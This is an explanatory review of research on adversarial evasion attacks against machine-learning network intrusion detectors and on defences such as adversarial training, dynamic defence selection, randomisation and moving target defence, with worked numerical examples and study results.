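# Dynamic defence selection for machine-learning intrusion detection

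## How do machine-learning intrusion detectors work, and how are they evaded?

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alert when some of it looks malicious. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks, so they miss attacks that nobody has catalogued. Many newer systems instead use a machine-learning model, which trains on labelled recordings of traffic and then labels new traffic as benign or as a kind of attack. Such a model can catch attacks that match no signature, but it is often vulnerable to evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters malicious traffic slightly until the model labels it benign.

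Researchers have proposed many defences against evasion, but none works best in every case. Dynamic defence selection means keeping several defences ready and choosing among them while the detector runs.

In this literature, "attack" can mean either an attack on the network, such as a flood of requests that knocks a server offline, or an evasion attack on the model, which tries to disguise that flood.

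### From packets to a label

Networks carry data in small units called packets. Monitoring software groups the packets that share addresses and a protocol, and writes one record, called a flow, for the whole exchange. *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Tafreshian and Zhang, 2024) explains that a single packet can show a malformed header, but only a flow shows a handshake that one side never completed, and a port scan is visible only across several flows.

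The model receives each flow as a row of numbers called features. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) starts from a standard set of 43, including packet counts, bytes per second from source to destination, and the length of the longest packet. The raw values need preparation first, so *DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) removes redundant features, puts the numerical ones on a common scale and turns categories, such as the protocol, into numbers. The model then computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score, which should be "brute force" for the password-guessing flow.

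Nearly all research on evasion assumes that the model never changes after training, as elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) point out in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. This helps the attacker a good deal, because a fixed model always gives the same answer to the same flow. Whatever an attacker learns about the model stays true, and an altered flow that evades it once will evade it again. In the paper's experiments, regular retraining on recent traffic made gradient-based evasion less effective, even though the new training data contained no altered flows.

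### A bounded change to a flow

Evasion happens after training, when the model is in use. (Tampering with the training data is a separate threat, called poisoning.) In the notation of Tafreshian and Zhang, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the feature vector x so that the label changes:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), limits the size of the perturbation δ. Size is most commonly measured by the maximum norm, so no single feature may change by more than ε.

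Evasion can take only a small change, as an example with invented numbers shows. A linear detector multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and raises an alert if the score is at least 1.0. The attacker has a budget of 0.1 and can change the speed and length of the connection, but not what the server sends back.

| Feature (scaled from 0 to 1) | Weight | Original flow | Altered flow |
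|---|---|---|---|
| Packets per second | +3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Duration | −2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Bytes returned by the server | +1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Score** | | **1.30** | **0.80** |

The attacker has guessed passwords a little more slowly over a longer connection, and the score has dropped below the threshold. For a linear detector, the largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights of the features the attacker can alter, which here is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. With ε = 0.05, the drop would be at most 0.25, the score would be at least 1.05, and the detector would still raise an alert.

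Each additional feature the attacker controls adds its weight to that sum, so the same ε does more damage in a dataset with more features. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, estimate that an ε of 0.02 is about 1.57 times as strong on data with 190 features as on data with 77, assuming that strength grows with the square root of the number of features.

The meaning of ε also depends on how features are scaled. If each feature is scaled so that its smallest recorded value is 0 and its largest is 1, an ε of 0.1 permits a change of a tenth of the whole range. One enormous download in the training data can stretch the byte count's range so far that a tenth of it is more bytes than an ordinary flow carries. Olukola and Rahimi instead scale features by their standard deviation, so an ε of 0.1 would mean a tenth of a standard deviation. Budgets from different papers are therefore not directly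 comparable. A small ε also does not show that anyone could send traffic with the altered features.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker in the example needed to know whether to raise or lower each feature. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can easily compute this. An attacker with black-box access knows nothing about the model's internals. Grey-box access means partial knowledge, such as knowing the training data but not the parameters.

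A black-box attacker who can submit flows and see their scores can still learn a lot about the model. In the example, raising the packet rate from 0.60 to 0.61 gives a score of 1.33, and lowering it to 0.59 gives 1.27. Dividing the 0.06 difference in score by the 0.02 difference in packet rate gives 3, which is exactly the hidden weight. If the attacker sees only the final label, the search takes more work but is still possible.

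elShehaby and Matrawy object that outsiders do not normally see the output of an intrusion detector at all. They regard transfer as a more practical route. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar traffic, builds the altered flows against the substitute with full white-box access, and sends them to the real detector without asking it anything. This works to the extent that two models trained on similar data make similar mistakes.

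### The attacks that experiments use

Most of the attacks in the defence-selection experiments are gradient-based. The attacker uses the gradient to find how a small change in each feature would affect the model's error. In a linear model, this effect depends mainly on the weights.

- **FGSM** (fast gradient sign method) does in one step what the worked example did: it moves each feature by the full budget in whichever direction increases the error.
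- **BIM** (basic iterative method) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total within the budget.
- **PGD** (projected gradient descent) works in the same way, usually from a random starting point.
- **AutoPGD** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it goes.

BIM and PGD are so similar that it is doubtful whether they should count as two attacks. In *SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), the successor to DYNAMITE, the undefended model has identical scores under both, to two decimal places, on all four datasets. The study's nine attacks are therefore in effect eight. The nine also include two other relatives of FGSM, SINI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM, which were designed to produce altered inputs that transfer better between models.

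DeepFool also uses gradients, but it looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the boundary between two labels, rather than working within a fixed size limit.

ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) estimates gradients from pairs of queries, as in the calculation above, so it doesn't need direct access to them. This is slow, and *A Comprehensive Review* (2026) reports that it takes thousands of queries per sample. HopSkipJump uses only the model's final labels to search along the decision boundary.

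Generative attacks train a neural network, the generator, to disguise malicious traffic. It takes a malicious flow and random noise as input and outputs an altered flow. A second network, the discriminator, learns from the detector's labels to tell benign flows from malicious ones, so it can stand in for the detector. The generator trains until the discriminator classifies its output as benign.

CaFA (cost-aware feasible attack) is designed for tabular data such as flow records. It accounts for how hard each feature is to change and tries to keep the altered row consistent with the relations between columns in real data.

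### Four families of defence

The SAGE study has a portfolio of ten defences, which Chen and colleagues sort into four families.

Adversarial training is the largest group, with four members. It adds altered flows to the training data under their correct labels. In PGD training, the attack runs inside the training loop. For each flow, PGD searches for the perturbation within the budget that makes the model's error largest, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that error. The TRADES training objective has two terms. One rewards correct labels on unaltered flows, and the other penalises any difference between the model's output on a flow and its output on an altered copy. A coefficient on the second term sets how much accuracy on ordinary traffic the designer will give up for stability. Tafreshian and Zhang warn that the model may overfit to synthetic data if the altered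 flows in training do not resemble what real attackers send.

The second family changes the training process without searching for worst cases. The Gaussian augmenter, for instance, adds copies of the training flows with random noise on their features. This takes little computation, but random noise rarely shifts a flow in the direction that most increases the model's error, which is the direction an attacker deliberately chooses.

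Distillation trains one model on the output of another. The second model learns from graded targets, such as 80% brute force, 15% benign and 5% something else, rather than a single label such as "brute force". This tends to make it respond less abruptly to small changes in its input. Defensive distillation uses only this training. RSLAD (robust soft label adversarial distillation) starts from a first model that already has adversarial training, and uses its graded output as the target for both clean and altered flows.

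Finally, input processing modifies the flow before it reaches the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. Feature squeezing reduces the precision of the flow's features. If the system rounds a feature to the nearest tenth, 0.58 and 0.62 both become 0.6, which removes a perturbation that moved the feature from one value to the other. Rounding can also remove real differences of that size between benign and malicious traffic. The other input-processing defence adds random noise to each incoming flow.

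### Detection rate, false positives and macro-F1

Take 1,000 flows, of which 100 are malicious (the numbers are again invented).

| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Actually malicious** | 80 | 20 |
| **Actually benign** | 45 | 855 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of malicious flows that the detector catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that set off an alert, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

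The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. Here it is 0.71 for the malicious class and 0.96 for the benign class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores, which is 0.84 here. Because every class has equal weight, a detector cannot get a high macro-F1 by doing well on benign traffic alone. Chen and colleagues choose this equal weighting because some kinds of attack are very rare in their data.

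If evasion gets another 40 malicious flows past the detector, the detection rate halves to 40%, while the false-positive rate stays at 5%. Accuracy, the share of all flows labelled correctly, falls only from 93.5% to 89.5%, which is why it is a poor guide to evasion. Macro-F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.69.

Macro-F1 is also an imperfect measure of evasion. When a detector distinguishes several kinds of attack, confusing one kind with another lowers the score, even though the detector still raises an alert and the intruder has not really evaded detection.

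### The datasets

Four collections of recorded traffic account for much of the work on evasion and its defences.

- **UNSW-NB15** (2015) comes from the Australian Centre for Cyber Security and mixes real benign traffic with synthetic attacks of nine types.
- **WUSTL-IIoT** (2021) records about a million samples from an industrial testbed under simulated attack.
- **CIC-IDS-2017** holds five days of traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity generated in July 2017, with simulated office users and a schedule of attacks.
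- **CSE-CIC-IDS2018** is the larger successor from the same institute. A version in a standard flow format has about 18.9 million flows, some 12% of them malicious.

The SAGE experiments add X-IIoTID and Edge-IIoTset, both of which contain traffic from connected devices.

Datasets with the same name can differ between papers. UNSW-NB15 has 49 features in Tafreshian and Zhang, 43 in Chen and colleagues, and 190 in Olukola and Rahimi, who probably gave each value of a category its own column. The number of features affects how strong a budget is, so results on UNSW-NB15 from different papers need to be compared with care.

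### How well evasion works at present

The broadest recent test is *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026). Alatawi generated altered flows using eight attacks against one neural network, then measured how that network and fourteen other detectors performed on them. The results for the other fourteen show how well the attacks transfer to detectors they were not built against. The data combine several earlier datasets, and the attacks alter features rather than packets.

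Average recall fell from 0.87 on clean data to 0.67 on a test set that mixes 205,224 altered malicious flows with 230,879 unaltered ones. Because of that mix, the drop understates the effect of the alterations. If recall on the unaltered flows stayed at 0.87, recall on the altered ones was about 0.45, so some 55% of them evaded detection. The paper's abstract gives the average success rate against undefended models as 0.41, but its results section gives 0.56. Only 0.56 fits the rest of the data, including this estimate.

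The averages do not show how widely the attacks differed. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool had median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88 across the detectors, while HopSkipJump averaged 0.53 and ZOO did worse.

Chen and colleagues found a similar ordering on an undefended neural network in the SAGE experiments. On UNSW-NB15, the network's macro-F1 was 90.7% on clean data. It fell only to 83.5% under ZOO, but to 43.2% under FGSM, 30.8% under PGD, 28.7% under CaFA and 10.8% under DeepFool.

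Part of the drop in these scores comes from errors that evasion would not cause. Chen and colleagues applied each attack to the whole test set, apparently including the benign flows, but an intruder has little reason to disguise harmless traffic as an attack. On WUSTL-IIoT, macro-F1 under DeepFool is 1.4%. If the benign flows had kept their correct labels, the benign class alone would have held the average higher than that.

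The choice of detector matters about as much as the choice of attack. In Alatawi's test, random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and LightGBM (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the last) had similar recall on clean data (0.97 and 0.98). But by the arithmetic above, random forest caught roughly 29% of the altered flows and LightGBM roughly 75%. Atif and Ali report a similar gap between XGBoost, another tree-based model, and a language model that reads each flow as a line of text. The two were statistically tied on ordinary test data from a single network, but under evasion attacks with a medium budget, the language model's F1 was about 17 points higher.

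## Why might several defences protect better than one?

Two separate arguments, specialisation and unpredictability, favour keeping several defences. First, different defences work best against different attacks, so a system that matches the defence to the attack should do better than any single defence. Second, an attacker who cannot tell which defence will handle a flow cannot tailor the flow to that defence.

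Specialisation helps only if the system can tell the attacks apart. Unpredictability can help even if the system cannot identify the attack, but only if the attacker has no single attack that beats every defence in the portfolio (the set of defences the system can choose from).

### Specialisation

The DYNAMITE paper by Chen and colleagues opens with a chart of how well each defence performs against each attack, which shows that the best defence changes with the attack.

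Their results also show how much better matching could do. The table below compares the macro-F1 scores (in per cent) of the best fixed defence and an oracle, a benchmark that picks the best defence in hindsight for each combination of attack and budget.

| Attack | UNSW-NB15: PGD training | UNSW-NB15: oracle | WUSTL-IIoT: feature squeezing | WUSTL-IIoT: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.0 | 83.2 | 59.6 | 77.7 |
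| PGD | 68.7 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 87.2 |
| AutoPGD | 71.0 | 82.4 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| DeepFool | 39.7 | 55.2 | 5.6 | 27.9 |
| ZOO | 87.4 | 90.8 | 83.6 | 94.6 |
| **Average (with BIM)** | **69.6** | **79.2** | **58.5** | **75.2** |

The oracle, which picks the best defence for each attack and budget, is ahead by an average of 9.6 points on UNSW-NB15 and 16.7 points on WUSTL-IIoT. These margins are the most that such selection could have added. Under FGSM on UNSW-NB15, the possible gain is only 1.2 points because PGD training was already close to the best choice.

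It is also hard to know in advance which fixed defence to use. In the SAGE study, Chen and colleagues added three attacks and one defence, and the best fixed defence on WUSTL-IIoT changed from feature squeezing to TRADES, although both studies included both defences. On X-IIoTID and Edge-IIoTset, the Gaussian augmenter was best.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give a theoretical reason why one model may not be able to defend against every type of attack. In their example, a model labels each input +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the correct label. Many weak features each lean only slightly towards it, but their sum is a good guide. Suppose the sum of 100 weak features averages 20 when the label is +1 and −20 when it is −1.

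- An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.4 can move the sum by 40, from 20 to −20, but cannot turn the strong feature from 1 into −1.
- An attacker who can change the features by 2 in total can reverse the strong feature, but can move the sum by only 2.

A model that relies on the strong feature resists small changes spread over every feature, but fails when the attacker concentrates on that feature. A model that relies on the sum has the opposite weakness. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, on this data, no model can have an average error rate below 50% across the two attacks. A model that always gives the same answer would also have a 50% error rate.

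The effect is less extreme on real data. In their experiments on images, models trained against several kinds of perturbation usually made 5–10% more errors than models trained against one kind. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against one kind can reduce robustness to others. But these results concern attacks that change the input in different ways, whereas FGSM and PGD both limit the largest change to any feature. The theorem therefore does not explain why FGSM and PGD might need different defences.

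### Recognising which defence to use

A selector sees the flow, but nobody tells it which attack produced the flow. The right defence must therefore be recognisable from the flow itself. Here are invented detection rates for two defences and two attacks:

| | Attack a | Attack b |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence A** | 90% | 30% |
| **Defence B** | 40% | 80% |

If attackers use a and b equally often, either defence on its own detects 60% of malicious flows. A perfect selector would send a to A and b to B, and detect 85%. A selector that always chose wrongly would detect 35%. If the selector is right with probability r, the detection rate is therefore

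0.85r + 0.35(1 − r)

The system detects 75% of attacks when its selector is right 80% of the time, but only 60% when the selector is right half the time, which is no better than having no selector.

A selector can also detect less than a single defence would. Suppose 90% of the malicious flows use attack a. Defence A alone then detects 84% of malicious flows, and a perfect selector detects 89%. The selector has to choose correctly more than 90% of the time to beat defence A, and it can gain at most five percentage points.

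In the SAGE experiments on WUSTL-IIoT, an oracle that chose the best defence for each flow scored 89.3% under PGD. The trained selector scored 60.9%, below the 67.2% that TRADES achieved on its own, and it did worse than TRADES under five of the nine attacks. So there was usually a defence that would have worked, but the selector often failed to identify it. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because with ten defences, one will sometimes give the right label by luck, and nothing in the flow would show in advance which one.

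### Unpredictability as a game

Now suppose the defender can learn nothing from the flow, and the attacker knows the detection rates in the table. If the defender always uses A, the attacker uses b, and the detection rate is 30%. If the defender always uses B, the attacker uses a, and the rate is 40%. The better fixed choice, B, therefore guarantees only 40%.

The defender can do better by choosing at random. If the system uses A with probability p, its detection rates are:

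- against attack a: 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p
- against attack b: 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

Both rates are 60% at p = 0.4. An attacker who knows p can do no better, as long as the individual draws remain unpredictable. No other mixture guarantees more, because an attacker who chooses between a and b with a fair coin limits both defences to 60%.

This guarantee is valuable only against an attacker who responds to the defender's choice. If every attacker always used attack a, defence A would detect 90% and the random mixture only 60%. In the DYNAMITE experiments, every defence faced the same altered flows, so the attacker was not responding to the choice of defence. On UNSW-NB15, random choice averaged 61.6%, eight points below the best fixed defence. That result is weak evidence about whether randomising would help against an attacker who adapts.

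Randomisation is an old idea in this field. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) added randomness to both training and detection. This made random forests more robust to evasion in experiments on intrusion-detection and spam data.

### Transfer limits the benefit

If the attacker can also use an attack c, which each defence detects only 20% of the time, the detection rate against c is 0.2p + 0.2(1 − p) = 20% for any p. No mixture can therefore guarantee more than 20%. Always using A also guarantees 20%, so randomising no longer improves the guaranteed detection rate.

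Attack c transfers, meaning that the same altered flow evades both defences. Specialisation cannot solve this either, because recognising c does not help if the portfolio has no effective defence against it. DeepFool is close to such an attack on WUSTL-IIoT, where even the DYNAMITE oracle scored only 27.9%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when random choice between two models helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the models' error rates against an attacker who picks the worst perturbation for each input. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model, but no single perturbation fools both. Random choice beats the better model if and only if

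P > |η₁ − η₂|

The best policy is then to use each model half the time, which gives an error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. (The best mixture in the game was 40:60 because that attacker chose between whole attacks, rather than picking a new perturbation for each input.)

For example, suppose both models have an error rate of 40%. If P is 30%, random choice reduces the error rate to 25%. If transfer leaves P at only 5%, the error rate is 37.5%, so adding the second model helps very little. If P is still 5% but the second model's error rate is 50%, the defender does better using the first model alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that transfer makes a large P very difficult to achieve in practice.

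Dbouk and Shanbhag tested random choice among networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A single adversarially trained network was 42.0% accurate under attack. Choosing at random among five networks trained to complement one another raised accuracy to 47.4%, and choosing among five that differed mainly in their random starting points raised it to 45.8%. If all five had been as robust as the single network, and no perturbation had fooled more than one of them, accuracy would have been about 88%. Random choice therefore achieved only a small fraction of the gain that would be possible if attacks did not transfer between networks.

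### Repeated attempts

The game's guarantee of 60% applies to one attempt. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

If defence B detects a flow that defence A misses, the random mixture detects that flow 60% of the time, because it uses B with probability 0.6. If the attacker sends the same flow N times and the system randomly chooses a defence again each time, the chance that it detects every attempt is 0.6 to the power N.

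| Attempts | Chance of detecting all of them | Chance that at least one evades detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 8% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

If the system always used B, it would detect this flow every time. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "Nag Factor" for the advantage that a random defence gives to attackers who keep trying, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They argue that designers should avoid randomness where possible.

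Their argument assumes that attempts take little effort and carry little risk, which is often untrue of intrusion detection. Five attempts at a 60% detection rate raise three alerts on average. An operator who blocks the attacker at the first alert keeps the attacker's chance of success at 40%, although an attacker with many addresses can start again. Repetition can also favour the defender. If an intrusion needs five flows, and the system detects each one independently with a probability of 60%, the chance that all five go undetected is about 1%.

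Repeating probes also helps an attacker who is still studying the detector. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes a randomised defender that misled a naive attacker by giving inconsistent answers. An attacker who knew about the randomness sent each probe several times and discarded the probes that received inconsistent answers, which increased the attack's success rate by 16.7%.

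### Who chooses, how often, and who answers

The two arguments lead to different designs. The main difference is in what makes the choice:

| What chooses | How it works | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The system draws a defence at random | Unpredictability |
| A schedule | The system rotates its defences in a set order | What the attacker has learned goes out of date |
| Feedback | The system favours defences that have recently done well | Specialisation, as attacks change over time |
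| A trained selector | A classifier predicts the best defence from the flow's features | Specialisation, for each flow |

DYNAMITE and SAGE use trained selectors, which normally send the same flow to the same defence every time and so offer little unpredictability. An attacker who can reproduce the selector can work out which defence it will choose and target the selector and that defence together.

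A schedule is predictable too, but it may still disrupt an attack that builds up its perturbation over many steps. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to an image and then removes it, ideally along with the attacker's perturbation. Accuracy under attack rose from 67% with the same noise every time to 88% with fresh noise each time, and cycling through three fixed noise patterns did equally well. An attacker who knew the cycle could plan for it, but the result suggests that a few alternatives can provide most of the benefit.

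The system can choose a defence for every flow or once per period, such as every hour. Choosing for every flow allows the closest match between flow and defence, but it also lets an attacker resend a flow to have the defence chosen again. With hourly switching, a repeated flow gets the same result until the next switch, so resending it before then gains the attacker nothing, but the attacker has an hour to study one defence.

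Finally, a system with several detectors can choose one at random to classify each input, or it can take a majority vote. Voting works better when attacks transfer poorly between detectors, and worse when they transfer well. If a perturbation fools one of three detectors, a random choice catches it two times in three and a vote catches it every time. If it fools two of the three, a random choice still catches it one time in three, but a vote never does. Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of perturbation, may be robust to neither.

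Random choice also takes less computation than running every network. When Dbouk and Shanbhag compared ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-10, running one at random was about as robust as running all four and adding their scores, and took a quarter of the computation.

*HybridMTD* combines the two approaches by drawing a random subset of models for each input and taking a majority vote among them. MTD stands for moving target defence, which means changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date.

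### Running several defences together

A system can apply several defences to every flow instead of choosing one. The system in *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) first screens for unusual flows using an isolation forest, a model that detects inputs that are easy to separate from the rest. It then smooths the features and takes a majority vote among several classifiers. Under attack on the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset, it was 17.4 percentage points more accurate than an undefended neural network. *SHIELD-IDS* argues that an attacker would have to get past each layer independently, but it leaves attacks designed for the whole system to future work. The layers are not independent if one small perturbation can pass the screen and fool most of the classifiers.

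Tafreshian and Zhang combined adversarial training, rebalancing of the training data, feature engineering, ensembles and tuning. They tested one ensemble of traditional models and one of deep-learning models, adding the measures in stages. The figures below show recall on altered traffic. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 intrusion dataset.

| Measures in place | NSL-KDD: traditional | NSL-KDD: deep learning | UNSW-NB15: traditional | UNSW-NB15: deep learning |
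|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble only | 5.0% | 15.7% | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| + adversarial training and balancing | 64.4% | 72.2% | 51.2% | 68.9% |
| + feature engineering and preprocessing | 75.9% | 79.7% | 61.1% | 78.6% |
| + tuning | 91.0% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |

Accuracy on ordinary traffic also improved, from 75.0% to 94.4% for the traditional ensemble on UNSW-NB15. But the first row of the table shows that using several models was not enough on its own. Tafreshian and Zhang built the altered flows against an ensemble of four traditional models, and the flows evaded the deep-learning ensemble almost as well, which is another example of transfer.

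It is harder to say which of the other measures mattered, because each stage builds on the last. Tuning apparently raised the traditional ensemble's recall on UNSW-NB15 from 61.1% to 98.7%, although the paper describes the gains from tuning as incremental. Tafreshian and Zhang used altered flows from their own generator to train and test the models, so the results do not show how well the framework would work against a different kind of attack.

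*A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks* (Roshan, 2026) combines adversarial training, which strengthens the detector against particular attacks, with Gaussian data augmentation, which adds random noise meant to protect against changes in many directions. FGSM reduced the undefended detector's accuracy to 26.5%, and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that causes an error, reduced it to 49.6%. With the combined defence, accuracy was 96.6% under FGSM and 89.2% under the Carlini and Wagner attack.

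These are large improvements, but Roshan designed the defence for those two attacks and tested it with very small perturbations. Both ε and the Carlini and Wagner attack's confidence setting ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0009. The smallest ε in the SAGE experiments was 0.01, about eleven times Roshan's largest, though the features may be on different scales.

A combined defence does not have to recognise the attack, so it avoids the errors that a selector makes. But a single configuration must then handle every attack, and Tramèr and Boneh found that models lost accuracy under that condition. It is not clear which problem is worse for intrusion detection. Chen and colleagues compared their trained selector in SAGE with random choice, the best fixed defence, a simpler selector and the oracle, but not with a vote among the same ten defences.

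## Does switching models unpredictably stop an attacker from learning the detector?

Designers switch between models so that an attacker's knowledge of the detector goes out of date. In experiments on malware and network traffic, switching made some attacks harder, but it helped much less against altered inputs that evade most of the models in the pool.

### From moving networks to moving models

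Moving target defence began as a way to protect computer networks. In *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019) trace its roots to fault-tolerant software of the 1970s and date its rise as a research field to 2009, when a US government research programme promoted it. For instance, a defender might keep changing a server's address so that an attacker's map of the network becomes useless. Designers have to decide what to move, how and when. For a classifier, this usually means deciding which models to keep, how to choose among them, and how often to choose again.

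Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati proposed MTDeep, an early version for neural networks, in 2018. It picks one network from a small pool to classify each input. Rashid and Such (2023) explain in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* that the probability of picking each network comes from a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a set of probabilities first, and the other player responds to them. The game is Bayesian because the defender doesn't know whether that player is an attacker or an ordinary user. The solution therefore has to balance accuracy on ordinary inputs against resistance to attack.

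If one model does best against every attack, the solution to such a game is to always use that model, so the attacker faces a fixed detector.

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, raised a different objection to MTDeep. Its pool has only three to six models, and its designers assume that the attacker knows them all, so the only secret is which one will be used next. Song and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to construct one input that fools every model in the pool, in which case hiding the choice of model does not protect against it.

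Their alternative, fMTD, keeps the models secret. It is meant for devices such as driver-assistance cameras, where every car of one type normally carries the same network and an attacker can buy a car to extract that network. With fMTD, each car makes its own networks after delivery. It randomly changes the parameters of the factory network and retrains the result, repeating this to get several "fork" models. The forks then vote on each image. If they disagree too much, the system treats the image as an attack and can ask the driver to decide.

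In Song and colleagues' tests, images built to fool the factory network fooled a new network only 7% to 17% of the time, so a majority of the forks would usually be right. Alatawi found much more transfer between intrusion detectors. Song and colleagues also assumed that the attacker has the factory network but not the forks. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* that making new detectors takes computing time and memory, and may increase false positives.

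### How StratDef builds and mixes its models

Researchers have tested moving target defence most directly in malware detection, where the model classifies a program rather than a network flow. Each feature is 1 if the program has some property, such as a call to a particular system function, and 0 otherwise. An attacker can often change a 0 to a 1 by adding code that never runs, but changing a 1 to a 0 is harder because the program may need what the attacker removes.

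Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, built a moving target defence for this setting. They start with a large set of candidates: decision trees, neural networks, random forests and support vector machines, both undefended and with defences such as adversarial training and distillation. They then test every candidate on datasets with different proportions of altered malware, and score it with the formula

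score = accuracy + F1 + AUC − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random malicious program above a random benign one. A perfect model would score 3.

Rashid and Such compare two ways of choosing models from this ranking. "Best" takes the five highest-scoring models at each level of attack. "Variety" takes the highest-scoring model from each family, such as the best random forest and the best neural network, in the hope that an altered program that fools one family will not fool another.

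Finally, StratDef assigns each chosen model a probability in one of three ways. It can solve a Stackelberg game like MTDeep's, make each model's probability proportional to its rank, or give every model the same probability. With four models, the ranking method gives the worst model 10% and the others 20%, 30% and 40%. When a program arrives, StratDef uses these probabilities to pick one model at random, and only that model classifies the program.

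Rashid and Such tested the system on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, and SLEIPNIR, a collection of Windows programs. They built altered malware by running eleven attacks against four substitute models. At the highest threat level, every test input was altered malware, so accuracy was the share the system caught.

On DREBIN, the best version of StratDef caught 52.6% of the attacks, compared with 7% for an undefended neural network and at most 30% for a majority vote among StratDef's own models. On SLEIPNIR, where the attacker could only add features, the best version caught all of them.

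These results support choosing good models more than choosing them unpredictably. Single models with heavy adversarial training also caught more than 50% on DREBIN and more than 90% on SLEIPNIR. The game-theoretic version of StratDef did slightly better than the ranked one, although it used at most 30% of the available models against the strongest attacker, and sometimes only one. Choosing models with equal probability, the least predictable method, gave the worst results. Rashid and Such also appear to have used the same attack datasets to set StratDef's probabilities and to test it, which would inflate its scores.

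A separate test with a black-box attacker provides better evidence for switching, because StratDef had not prepared for that attack. The attacker sent programs to the detector, trained a substitute neural network on the answers, and used the substitute to design altered malware. On DREBIN, at most 19% of the altered programs evaded StratDef, fewer than evaded the other defences in the comparison. A substitute may be harder to train when several models supply the answers. But StratDef's models were also strong, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

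### What happened when Rashid and Such attacked the moving targets

A year later, Rashid and Such attacked StratDef and three other moving target defences, using DREBIN, SLEIPNIR and a newer collection of Android apps called AndroZoo. The three others work as follows:

- **DeepMTD** makes several variants of one neural network by changing its weights, and compares their answers. It makes new variants when the system is idle.
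- **Morphence** also makes variants of one model and gives some of them adversarial training. It returns the answer of the most confident variant, and replaces the variants after a set number of queries.
- **MTDeep** draws one model for each input, as above.

The first attack relied on transfer. The attacker trained four substitutes from different families (a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine) and altered a program until it fooled at least three of them before sending it to the real detector. This directly counters model switching, because an input that fools most kinds of model will probably fool whichever one is in use.

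In the second attack, which used no substitutes, the attacker copied features from benign programs into the malware step by step and queried the detector until it classified the malware as benign. A black-box attacker chose the features at random, while a grey-box attacker, who had the training data, started with those most common in benign programs.

| Evasion rate | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
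|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer, average of the attack methods | 56% | 12.9% | 50.3% |
| Black-box transfer, highest | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Black-box queries, average | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| Grey-box queries, average | 84.6% | 91% | 79.6% |

The transfer rates count only altered programs that had already fooled the substitutes, so the 96.3% is not the share of all malware that an attacker could disguise. The query averages include defences that do not move, such as voting. Even so, fewer than 100 queries were enough to evade most of the defences on DREBIN and AndroZoo, and fewer than 150 on SLEIPNIR. Neither attacker knew that the detector was a moving target.

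In these tests, the game behind MTDeep always selected a single model, so the system never switched. DeepMTD's outputs barely changed either. Both did poorly throughout. Most of the defences did no better against the black-box transfer attack than a single adversarially trained neural network.

StratDef did switch models, and it resisted transfer attacks better than the other defences. On AndroZoo, fewer than 1% of the altered programs evaded it under the black-box transfer attack, but it was still vulnerable to grey-box queries. Rashid and Such designed StratDef themselves, so an independent test of this comparison would be valuable.

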